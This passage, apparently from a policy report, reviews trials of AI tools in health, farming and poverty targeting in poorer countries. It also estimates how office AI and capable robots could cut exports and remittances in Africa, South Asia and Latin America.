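AI reduced unneeded malaria tests but added tests for the other two conditions without finding significantly more cases. An obvious possible explanation is that training data come largely from rich countries, where tests are easier to get, but the Kano study did not test this. Agweyu and colleagues raise it as a general concern about medical AI in poorer countries. The Kano researchers had, however, designed their instructions to the model to discourage excessive testing.

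The model also received only what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Like the weaker business owners in Kenya, the health workers struggled to tell good advice from bad. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctors'.

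The study also casts doubt on evaluations that rely on written records. Senior doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients, but had not met them, judged that about 63% of plans had errors without AI and 48% with it. The doctors who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. Some of the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues measured at Penda may likewise reflect better notes rather than better care.

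### Mothers and farmers

PROMPTS sends health messages to pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya and answers their questions by text. Rajet Vatsa and colleagues randomized access across 40 health facilities and followed women from pregnancy until after birth. The World Bank reports that women with access learned more about their health and sought care more often. Both could prevent deaths, but neither directly measures health. The trial tested the service as a whole, so it cannot show how much AI added to ordinary text messages. More than 3 million people have enrolled, which suggests that such a service can reach a large population.

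Weather forecasts are easier to use than chatbots. In a study of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a forecast of when the 2022 monsoon would arrive. Farmers had the forecast more than a month ahead, so they could still decide how much to plant. Those who learned that the rains would come earlier than they expected could invest more, while the others could save their money. According to the World Bank, the benefits were more than half those of large irrigation schemes.

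This trial measured the value of an accurate forecast, however it was produced, although the Bank cites it in support of AI forecasting. AI makes such forecasts cheaper. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing power, but the finished model may run on a laptop, so a poor country's weather service could use one without buying a supercomputer. In 2025 India's government sent monsoon forecasts made with AI to about 38 million farmers. The Telangana results give good reason to expect that many of them benefited, provided the forecasts were accurate where they lived.

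### The case for small AI

Several of these tools are what the World Bank calls "small AI", meaning AI designed for places with weak networks, unreliable power and few specialists. The model itself can be large. Rori runs on one in a distant data centre, but pupils reach it by text message. Other tools, such as Nuru, work without a connection. Nuru runs on a phone and diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf, and it has proved more accurate than government farm advisers.

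In the Bank's view, most development problems do not need the most capable AI. A tool that does one job is cheaper to run than a general chatbot, and it is easier to check because researchers can test it on a few thousand leaves or X-rays.

The usefulness of a screening tool depends on how many healthy people it wrongly flags, as well as how many sick people it finds. Cough Against TB, an Indian app that screens for tuberculosis using the sound of a person's cough, correctly flags nine in ten people who have the disease. If 50 of 10,000 villagers had tuberculosis, the app would find about 45 of them. If it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the others, 1,990 healthy people would need a further test, or about 44 for every case found. The value of AI that reads chest X-rays depends on the alternative. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, it was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. At health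 camps in Nigeria, adding it to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and raised the cost significantly.

Developers can adapt a model to a country in several ways. The cheapest is to leave the model unchanged and connect it to local documents. Buenos Aires did this with its WhatsApp assistant, which now looks up the city's rules on more than 1,300 procedures before it answers. Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on local examples of a particular task. If the model barely works in the local language, developers must train it on much more text or build a new one. Nearly 200 people from 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, which extends an existing model. India's government gave the company Sarvam the use of more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months to build a model from scratch.

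Adapting AI to local dialects matters even for widely spoken languages. In one test, replacing a single key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%. Because the market may not fix such problems, the World Bank wants governments to share their data and help developers get computing power.

Small AI is a sensible approach for crop diseases and arithmetic. It is less convincing for open-ended problems like running a business or diagnosing any patient who walks in, because the trials of such uses in Kenya and Nigeria had disappointing results even with large models.

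### When tools move to another country

A model can fail in a new country because the people there differ from those it was trained on. Researchers affiliated with the University of Oxford trained a model on records from British emergency departments to identify patients likely to have COVID-19. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they tried it on patients from two hospitals in Viet Nam.

In Thailand, Google's tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected many photographs because of poor lighting and slowed clinics down. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours. But AI screening for the same disease has worked well in other poor countries, apparently because it suited the clinics. In Bangladesh, it let clinics screen 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got their results from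 AI were 30.1% more likely to follow through on a referral than those who waited for a person to examine the images.

Using phone data to find poor households proved harder to repeat. During the pandemic, Togo's government needed to send emergency cash quickly but had no list of the country's poorest people. Researchers used phone records and satellite images to predict who they were, and this method missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest areas.

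The method did badly in Bangladesh, even though researchers trained a new model on local data. They surveyed the spending of 5,000 households to learn which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then tried to find the poorest 21% of 106,000 households. The model found 32% of these poorest households. A conventional method, which predicts poverty from a household's possessions, found 52%, and choosing at random would have found 21%. Phone use in the area was only weakly related to poverty, and the researchers could not match 6% of households to any phone records.

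Using phone data is much cheaper than visiting every home. But in Bangladesh, 68% of the money allocated using phone data would have gone to households that were not among the poorest, compared with about 48% under the conventional method. The phone method would therefore get more money to the poorest only if home visits took more than about 38% of the programme's budget. It could still be the best choice in an emergency, when visits take too long or are unsafe.

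### What the trials leave open

Few AI tools have been tested this thoroughly. In a review for the World Bank, Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert found 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 17, or 0.2%, measured how a tool for frontline health workers affected patients or the quality, quantity or cost of care in places with few resources. The Bank presents the 0.2% as the share of all articles on AI in health care that measure such effects, but the count leaves out trials in well-equipped hospitals. It is still the relevant count for a health minister in a poor country.

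A programme that works in a trial may not work as well across a whole country. Rori costs $5 a pupil, not counting phones, which is about a tenth of what governments in low-income countries typically spend on a child's education in a year. Teachers supervised the Nigerian lessons, and a national programme would need many more teachers. If AI found twice as many heart defects, Kenya would also need more surgeons.

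Trials rarely measure effects on rivals or wages. Researchers could test whether the Kenyan adviser merely moved customers between shops by giving it to every business in some randomly chosen towns and comparing total sales with those in other towns. Wages could rise or fall. If AI let clinical officers do more of a doctor's work, clinics might pay officers more or hire fewer doctors. The World Bank warns that tools that make jobs such as teaching or radiology less attractive could eventually worsen the shortages they were meant to relieve.

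A trial in one country also cannot show whether AI narrows the gap with another. The estimates for tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana, 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, are higher than most of those from the United States. This is consistent with AI helping most where good teaching is scarce, but the tools, pupils and tests all differed. A fair comparison would give the same tutor to similar pupils in each country and then follow them into work, since an extra year's worth of mathematics may raise earnings much less in a country with few skilled jobs.

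## Comparing countries in Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Poorer countries face two separate risks from AI, losing income they already earn and missing gains that others receive. The Philippines has a lot to lose because many of its people are online, speak English and sell their work abroad. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has little such work to lose, but would struggle to benefit from AI because most of its people have no electricity. A single ranking would require weighing lost jobs in Manila against clinics without AI in Kinshasa, so it makes more sense to rank countries separately for each way AI could affect them.

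The income a country could lose, as a percentage of GDP, is:

L = Σ eᵢdᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the country's income from source i, such as call centres or clothing exports, dᵢ is the share of that income lost to AI, and rᵢ is the share of the loss that people recover through other work. If call centres bring in 8% of GDP, half of that is lost to AI and workers recover a quarter of the loss, the country loses 3% of GDP. Nobody knows d or r in advance, but statistics give a rough idea of e.

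The table compares fourteen countries in the three regions with the Philippines. The figures for remittances, the money that migrants send home, are World Bank data for 2025, taken from Lumistats' *Remittances Received by Country*. In the population column, which uses UN projections from 2025 to 2050, "very fast" means growth of more than 50%, "fast" means 30 to 50% and "slow" means less than 30%. The last two columns use rounded World Bank and International Telecommunication Union figures for about 2023. "Low" internet use means fewer than half of people are online, and "high" means more than 70%.

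| Country | Growth of working-age population | Exports that depend on cheap labour | Remittances (% of GDP) | People with electricity | Internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Very fast | Few; mostly oil | 7.8 | 60% | Low |
| Ethiopia | Very fast | Some clothing | – | 55% | Low |
| Kenya | Very fast | Some clothing and office work | 3.8 | 75% | Low |
| Egypt | Fast | Clothing, call centres | 11.4 | 100% | High |
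| DRC | More than doubles | Almost none; mostly minerals | 3.6 | 20% | Low |
| Rwanda | Very fast | Few | – | 65% | Low |
| India | Slow | Software and office work, clothing | 3.8 | 100% | Middle |
| Pakistan | Very fast | Textiles, some software | 9.9 | 95% | Low |
| Bangladesh | Slow | Clothing | 7.4 | 100% | Low |
| Nepal | Slow | Few | 32.3 | 95% | Middle |
| Brazil | Shrinks | Few; mostly farm goods, ore and oil | 0.2 | 100% | High |
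| Mexico | Slow | Cars, electronics | 3.6 | 100% | High |
| Colombia | Roughly flat | Some call centres; mostly oil and coal | 2.9 | 100% | High |
| Honduras | Fast | Clothing, car wiring | 30.1 | 95% | Middle |
| Philippines | Slow | Call centres, office work, electronics | 8.5 | 95% | High |

Lumistats has no 2025 remittance figure for Ethiopia or Rwanda. The remittance data also include the pay of seasonal workers abroad and of residents who work for foreign employers such as embassies, according to Our World in Data's *Remittances*. Population figures are weakest for the DRC, which last held a census in 1984.

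The IMF's preparedness index is a better guide to missed gains than to lost income. India scored 0.49 and ranked 72nd of 174 countries, while Bangladesh scored 0.38 and ranked 113th, according to NDTV's *International Monetary Fund Maps 174 Countries' Artificial Intelligence Readiness*. Nigeria scored 0.34, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *IMF scores Nigeria low in AI preparedness index*. Because richer countries nearly always score higher, *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) compares each country's score with the score predicted from its exports and scientific research. It identifies countries as standouts if they beat both that prediction and the typical score for their income group. Of the fifteen countries in the table, only India and Rwanda beat both.

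In the poorer countries that stood out, regulation and workforce policies contributed most to the result, and digital infrastructure contributed less. Rwanda can therefore rate as well prepared even though fewer than half of its people use the internet.

### How AI abroad could cut remittances

A Honduran village where nobody uses AI could still become poorer because of it. The remittances a country receives are:

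R = N × w × s

The amount migrants send home depends on how many of them send money, their average pay and the share of it they send. AI could reduce the number of senders if employers replaced migrants with machines, and it could lower their pay if Americans who lost office jobs competed for the same work. Remittances could also fall faster than pay. A builder in Houston who earns $3,000 a month, spends $2,500 and sends home $500 would have only $200 left to send if his pay fell by 10% and his living costs stayed the same.

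Migrants may instead cut their own spending when relatives need help. Campos-Vázquez and Esquivel (2021) compared these two effects in Mexico during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that remittances depended mainly on conditions in the country where migrants worked. Samoa, where remittances exceeded a quarter of GDP in 2024, is a smaller example. Its receipts stagnated in early 2025 as demand for workers eased in Australia and New Zealand (UN DESA, 2025).

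So far there is no sign that AI has reduced remittances. In Nepal they reached a record 33% of GDP in 2025/26, up from 27.8% a year earlier, according to ShareSansar's *International Day of Family Remittances Observed* (2026). *Remittance Growth* (Ramos, 2026) reports that El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras together received $47.7 billion in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Remittances to Mexico fell that year, but the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) attributes this largely to lower migration and about 160,000 deportations. More than 90% of the Mexicans deported had been sending money home and had lived in the United States for over four years. Mexicans and Hondurans often do similar jobs in the United States, so technology is unlikely to explain why remittances fell in Mexico but rose in Honduras.

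The effect of better AI on migrants will depend on the jobs they do. In *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States*, Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz (2025) studied recent migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic. Over fifty years, this group shifted from routine factory work to jobs such as construction and serving food, while other migrants and Americans shifted towards management and similar work. Most of the Central American and Dominican migrants have not finished secondary school. Viollaz and colleagues conclude that language models threaten their jobs less than AI combined with mobile robots would.

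Industrial robots did not reduce total migration from Latin America to the United States between 2000 and 2019, although they reduced demand for the region's better-educated migrants after 2010. This is only partly reassuring, because those robots were fixed in factories and could not do jobs such as plastering walls. Employers may also automate because migrants are scarce. When the United States ended its bracero programme, which had admitted Mexican farm workers, American workers' pay and employment did not rise, partly because farms changed their methods or produced less. Deportations could similarly encourage American firms to buy robots, which would make it harder for migrants to return.

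Office AI threatens remittances from professionals more than those from manual workers. India received $137 billion in remittances in 2024, more than any other country, and its central bank estimates that about 28% of its remittances come from the United States, where many Indians work in software. Nepalis and Bangladeshis more often work on building sites and in factories or homes in the Gulf states and Malaysia. The money they send their families is less exposed to office AI but would be much more exposed to capable robots.

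### Africa

The DRC is much more likely to miss out on AI's gains than to lose existing income to AI. It exports mainly copper and cobalt, and AI is increasing demand for copper, but mines will employ only a small part of a workforce that will more than double by 2050. *Harnessing and advancing Africa's future demographic dividend* (Cilliers, 2025) reports that the average Congolese woman was still having more than six children in 2023. It estimates that a country reaches the best balance between workers and dependants about 15 years after fertility falls to between 2.1 and 2.8 children per woman. Even if fertility fell that far immediately, the DRC would not reach that balance until the 2040s, when machines may be able to do much more of the work.

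Robots are a greater threat to Ethiopia than office AI. Its government built industrial parks for clothing factories, hoping to follow Bangladesh's example. In 2019, researchers at New York University found that base pay in these factories was $26 a month, the lowest of any major garment exporter. But productivity was low and many workers soon left. In 2022, the United States withdrew Ethiopia's duty-free access because of the war in Tigray. Ethiopia therefore has few factory jobs to lose, but capable robots could prevent it from gaining the millions it needs.

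AI that does office work would affect Kenya and Egypt sooner. Both sell call-centre and back-office work abroad, and Kenya's plan to add a million such jobs now looks very risky. Egypt has a larger outsourcing industry and much better internet access, so it has more to lose but is also better placed to gain. A large part of Egypt's remittances comes from the Gulf, where demand for Egyptian workers depends on oil prices as well as technology.

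Nigeria sells little low-wage work abroad, so its main risk is that power cuts and poor connections will keep firms from using AI well. Many Nigerian migrants have professional jobs in Britain and the United States. AI that does office work could therefore reduce Nigeria's remittances, which equal 7.8% of GDP, more than it reduces exports.

Rwanda has planned for AI more carefully than most poor countries. By mid-2026, more than 80 governments had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries to have done so, according to *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* (Kamanzi, 2026). In February 2026, it changed its purchasing rules to let public agencies buy prototypes. A health agency, for example, can now describe a problem, invite companies to propose solutions and pay the companies with the best proposals to continue.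 The companies keep the rights to their inventions, and small firms face fewer demands for financial guarantees and previous experience.

Despite its strategy, Rwanda is short of advanced skills and finance, its data are scattered and its computing costs are high, according to UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026). Nor is it clearly ahead of other African countries. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) assessed twenty African governments and gave Egypt and Ethiopia the highest scores. Over half had at least drafted a strategy, but few had backed it with a budget, laws or monitoring. Ethiopia's high score need not contradict the World Bank's statement about Rwanda, because in July 2025 the Bank had temporarily left Ethiopia out of its income groups while it waited for revised statistics.

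### South Asia

India has more office work to lose than any other country in the region, but it also has the best chance of gaining from AI. Its technology industry's exports are worth about 6% of GDP, but the industry employs about 1% of India's workers. As in Kenya, a collapse of the industry would therefore hurt exports and tax revenue more than total employment. The World Bank reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. It also reports that the parts of South Asia's economy most exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships.

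Pakistan faces a smaller threat from office AI. Only 12.7% of its workers are in occupations exposed to AI, and more than half of those are managers or professionals whom AI will probably assist, according to Dawn's *Will AI work with our demographic dividend?* (2025). The article describes a greater risk to the roughly one million people in IT and business services, who compete almost entirely on low wages. These industries are an important source of foreign currency, but remittances bring in about ten times as much as technology exports, and textile exports bring in nearly five times as much. Capable robots could reduce both remittances and textile exports while Pakistan's workforce is still growing very fast.

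Bangladesh is in a similar position but depends more on one industry. Its clothing exports are worth about 8.5% of GDP and remittances another 7.4%. Chatbots can help a factory deal with buyers but cannot sew, so Bangladesh's income is fairly safe until robots can handle cloth cheaply. The country could then lose its main export and many of its migrants' jobs at the same time.

Nepal's main export is its people's labour. Remittances pay for food, school fees and most of the country's imports, and the government taxes many of the goods families buy with them. Nepal's economy therefore depends heavily on how quickly employers in Malaysia and the Gulf automate the work of guards, cleaners and builders, which Nepal cannot control.

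### Latin America

Brazil has little foreign income that depends on cheap labour. Remittances are worth only 0.2% of GDP, and most exports are commodities such as soya, iron ore and oil. Its workforce will soon shrink, and machines could also fill some of the gaps. Brazil was one of the world's most unequal countries before generative AI, and AI is more likely to increase inequality within Brazil than to push the country as a whole far behind others.

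Mexico has been more exposed to robots than to office AI. Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?* found that robots in the United States slowed Mexico's export growth and pushed people from wage jobs into informal work. This shift into informal work was much smaller in districts dominated by car making, where Mexican factories also had robots. A country can therefore protect some of its exports by automating early, but this is easier for Mexico's car plants, many of which belong to rich multinationals, than for small sewing workshops.

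Colombia gets most of its export income from commodities, but its cities have many call centres that serve customers in Spain, the United States and the rest of Latin America. Working in Spanish does little to protect these centres from automation, because leading AI models handle Spanish almost as well as English.

Honduras is the most exposed of the four to capable robots. It exports clothing and car wiring to the United States, and it receives remittances equal to about 30% of its GDP, mostly from Hondurans who work there. Even without robots, a US recession or a change in US immigration policy could reduce both exports and remittances within months.

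### What protects some countries

Mineral wealth protects a country's exports more than it protects its workers. The World Bank expects sub-Saharan Africa's economy to grow by 4.3% in 2026, partly because of demand for critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo benefits from this demand whether or not its people use AI, but its households gain only if the government collects a fair share of mining profits and spends it well.

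Hardware exports can offset some losses in services. Electronics are the Philippines' largest goods export, and its chip assembly plants could gain orders from the same AI boom that threatens its call centres. Mexico also benefits from the boom by assembling servers. But a call-centre worker in Manila can't easily move to a chip plant, which needs technicians and machine operators.

India and Brazil can also rely on large home markets. Both have cheap national instant-payment systems, UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, so a local company can sell an AI service for the equivalent of a few cents. Nigeria has more people than Brazil, but its average income is much lower and unreliable power raises every firm's costs. A Nigerian company may therefore have to sell abroad much sooner than a Brazilian one.

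Cheap electricity could attract data centres. Ethiopia opened Africa's largest hydroelectric dam in September 2025, with a capacity of more than 5,000 megawatts, and Nepal already sells hydropower to India. But data centres also need a stable grid and good international connections. Ethiopia would probably gain more from using the power in homes and factories than in data centres, since almost half of its people have no electricity.

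Regional models such as Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre leads, can give Latin American schools and governments tools that cover local history and law better. They also make these users less dependent on American companies, but they would not save call-centre jobs. Their advantage over foreign models is limited because companies already have good commercial reasons to serve Spanish and Portuguese speakers. A comparable effort in African languages would not save call-centre jobs either, but it would probably help more people who have no good alternative. However, Africa has far less computing power and digital text to work with.

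### What governments could afford

Governments could use taxes to compensate people who lose work, but some have very little money to spare. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) gives comparable figures for seven of the countries. The last column shows debt divided by annual revenue.

| Country | Government revenue, 2025 (% of GDP) | Gross public debt, 2025 (% of GDP) | Debt in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
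| Brazil | 39.3 | 93.3 | 2.4 |
| Colombia | 27.4 | 59.9 | 2.2 |
| Mexico | 25.0 | 61.8 | 2.5 |
| India | 21.0 | 84.1 | 4.0 |
| Philippines | 20.3 | 59.4 | 2.9 |
| Egypt | 16.1 | 86.8 | 5.4 |
| Pakistan | 15.8 | 72.8 | 4.6 |

A support programme that cost 1% of GDP would take about 2.5% of government revenue in Brazil but more than 6% in Egypt or Pakistan. Brazil also has experience paying cash to millions of poor families. But its government spent 8% of GDP more than it collected in 2025, which limits how much more it can spend. Egypt and Pakistan have a harder problem, since a fall in remittances would reduce sales tax revenue just as more families needed help.

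Nigeria, Bangladesh and Kenya would probably need foreign help to support large numbers of displaced workers. Nigeria shows that a government with low debt can still be short of money. Its net debt (debt minus the government's financial assets) was only 35% of GDP in 2025, but the government collects little tax outside the oil industry. Bangladesh's government collects less than 10% of GDP in total. Kenya's net debt was 66% of GDP, and when its government tried to raise taxes in 2024, deadly protests forced it to withdraw the plan.

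### Office AI alone and AI with capable robots

If robots learn to do manual work, a completely different set of countries has the most income to lose. The next table illustrates this with invented assumptions. In the first case, AI halves a country's income from office work sold abroad and has no other effect. In the second, robots also halve income from clothing and textile exports and reduce remittances by a third. The export shares are rough calculations from industry and government figures, and the table counts "small" as zero.

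| Country | Office work sold abroad (% of GDP) | Clothing and textile exports (% of GDP) | Remittances (% of GDP) | Loss from office AI alone (% of GDP) | Loss with capable robots (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 8.6 | Small | 8.5 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| India | 6.0 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Pakistan | 0.9 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Bangladesh | Small | 8.5 | 7.4 | Small | 6.7 |
| Honduras | Small | Not counted | 30.1 | Small | At least 10.0 |
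| Nepal | Small | Small | 32.3 | Small | 10.8 |
| Brazil | Small | Small | 0.2 | Small | 0.1 |

With office AI alone, the Philippines and India lose most, while Honduras and Nepal lose very little. With capable robots, Nepal and Honduras lose most, and only Brazil loses less than India among the countries in the table. The Philippines does badly in both cases because outsourcing and remittances each bring in about $40 billion a year. Mexico would also move up the ranking if robots replaced people in its export factories, but the table leaves out factory exports because they contain so many imported parts.

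These losses depend entirely on the assumptions. The table overstates Bangladesh's loss, because Bangladeshi factories import much of their cotton and fabric and would buy less if they sold fewer clothes. It may also overstate the Philippines' loss in the second case. Philippine remittances rose to a record $39.6 billion in 2025, which an economist quoted by Metrobank credits to steady employment in health care, shipping and professional services. Nurses may be harder to replace than builders. But office AI alone could reduce remittances to India if Indian software engineers in the United States lost their jobs.

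The ranking for missed gains is different and changes less. With office AI alone, the DRC and Ethiopia are at greatest risk of missing out, because few of their people are online and about half or more have no electricity. Nigeria is close behind, followed by Rwanda and Kenya. South Asian countries generally have better electricity supplies but uneven internet use. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines are in the best position to use AI.

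Capable robots would probably widen these differences. Brazil's higher wages and shrinking workforce would give firms good reason to buy them, while low wages and scarce credit would delay their use in Ethiopia and the DRC. Ethiopia could therefore lose its chance to export clothes long before robots made its own farms and building sites more productive.

### Who could miss out within each country

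Rural people are the largest group likely to miss AI's benefits. In the DRC, only about 1% of rural people have electricity, so national averages don't reflect their living conditions. In countries with detailed data, AI could improve the work done in 441.8 million jobs, but about 66.9 million of those jobs belong to people without internet access, according to Human Resources Online. Rural families in Nepal and Honduras also depend on remittances, so they could lose income if robots replace migrant workers, without gaining anything from AI themselves.

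Women who don't have their own phones may miss out on AI even in households with internet access. A woman in rural Pakistan might be able to borrow her husband's phone to ask about a crop disease, but not to ask privately about contraception or how to leave him. Women's access can change quickly, though. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, found that the share of Pakistani women using mobile internet rose from 33% in 2023 to 45% in 2024. Robots that could sew would also deprive many women in Bangladesh of their own income, since women hold more than half of the country's garment jobs.

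Speakers of small languages are likely to wait longest for good AI tools. Guatemala has 22 Mayan languages and Nigeria has about 500, most with very little digital text. Latam-GPT works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, so it does little for a Guatemalan farmer who speaks only Mam. Younger relatives can often translate, but they may have moved to a city or to the United States.

Educated young job-seekers face the opposite problem. They usually have phones and know how to use AI, but they are looking for the entry-level office jobs it does best. Many were struggling to find work before generative AI. In India, 29% of young graduates were unemployed in 2022, compared with about 3% of young people who could not read or write, according to the ILO. Graduates can often wait for a better job because their families support them, while most less educated people cannot afford to. If AI reduced the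 number of entry-level office jobs, graduates' families would get less back from the school fees they had paid.

Governments have a strong political reason to help this group. Young people led the protests that defeated Kenya's tax plan in 2024. In September 2025, young protesters brought down Nepal's government after it banned most social media. Many of their friends and relatives had already gone abroad to find work.
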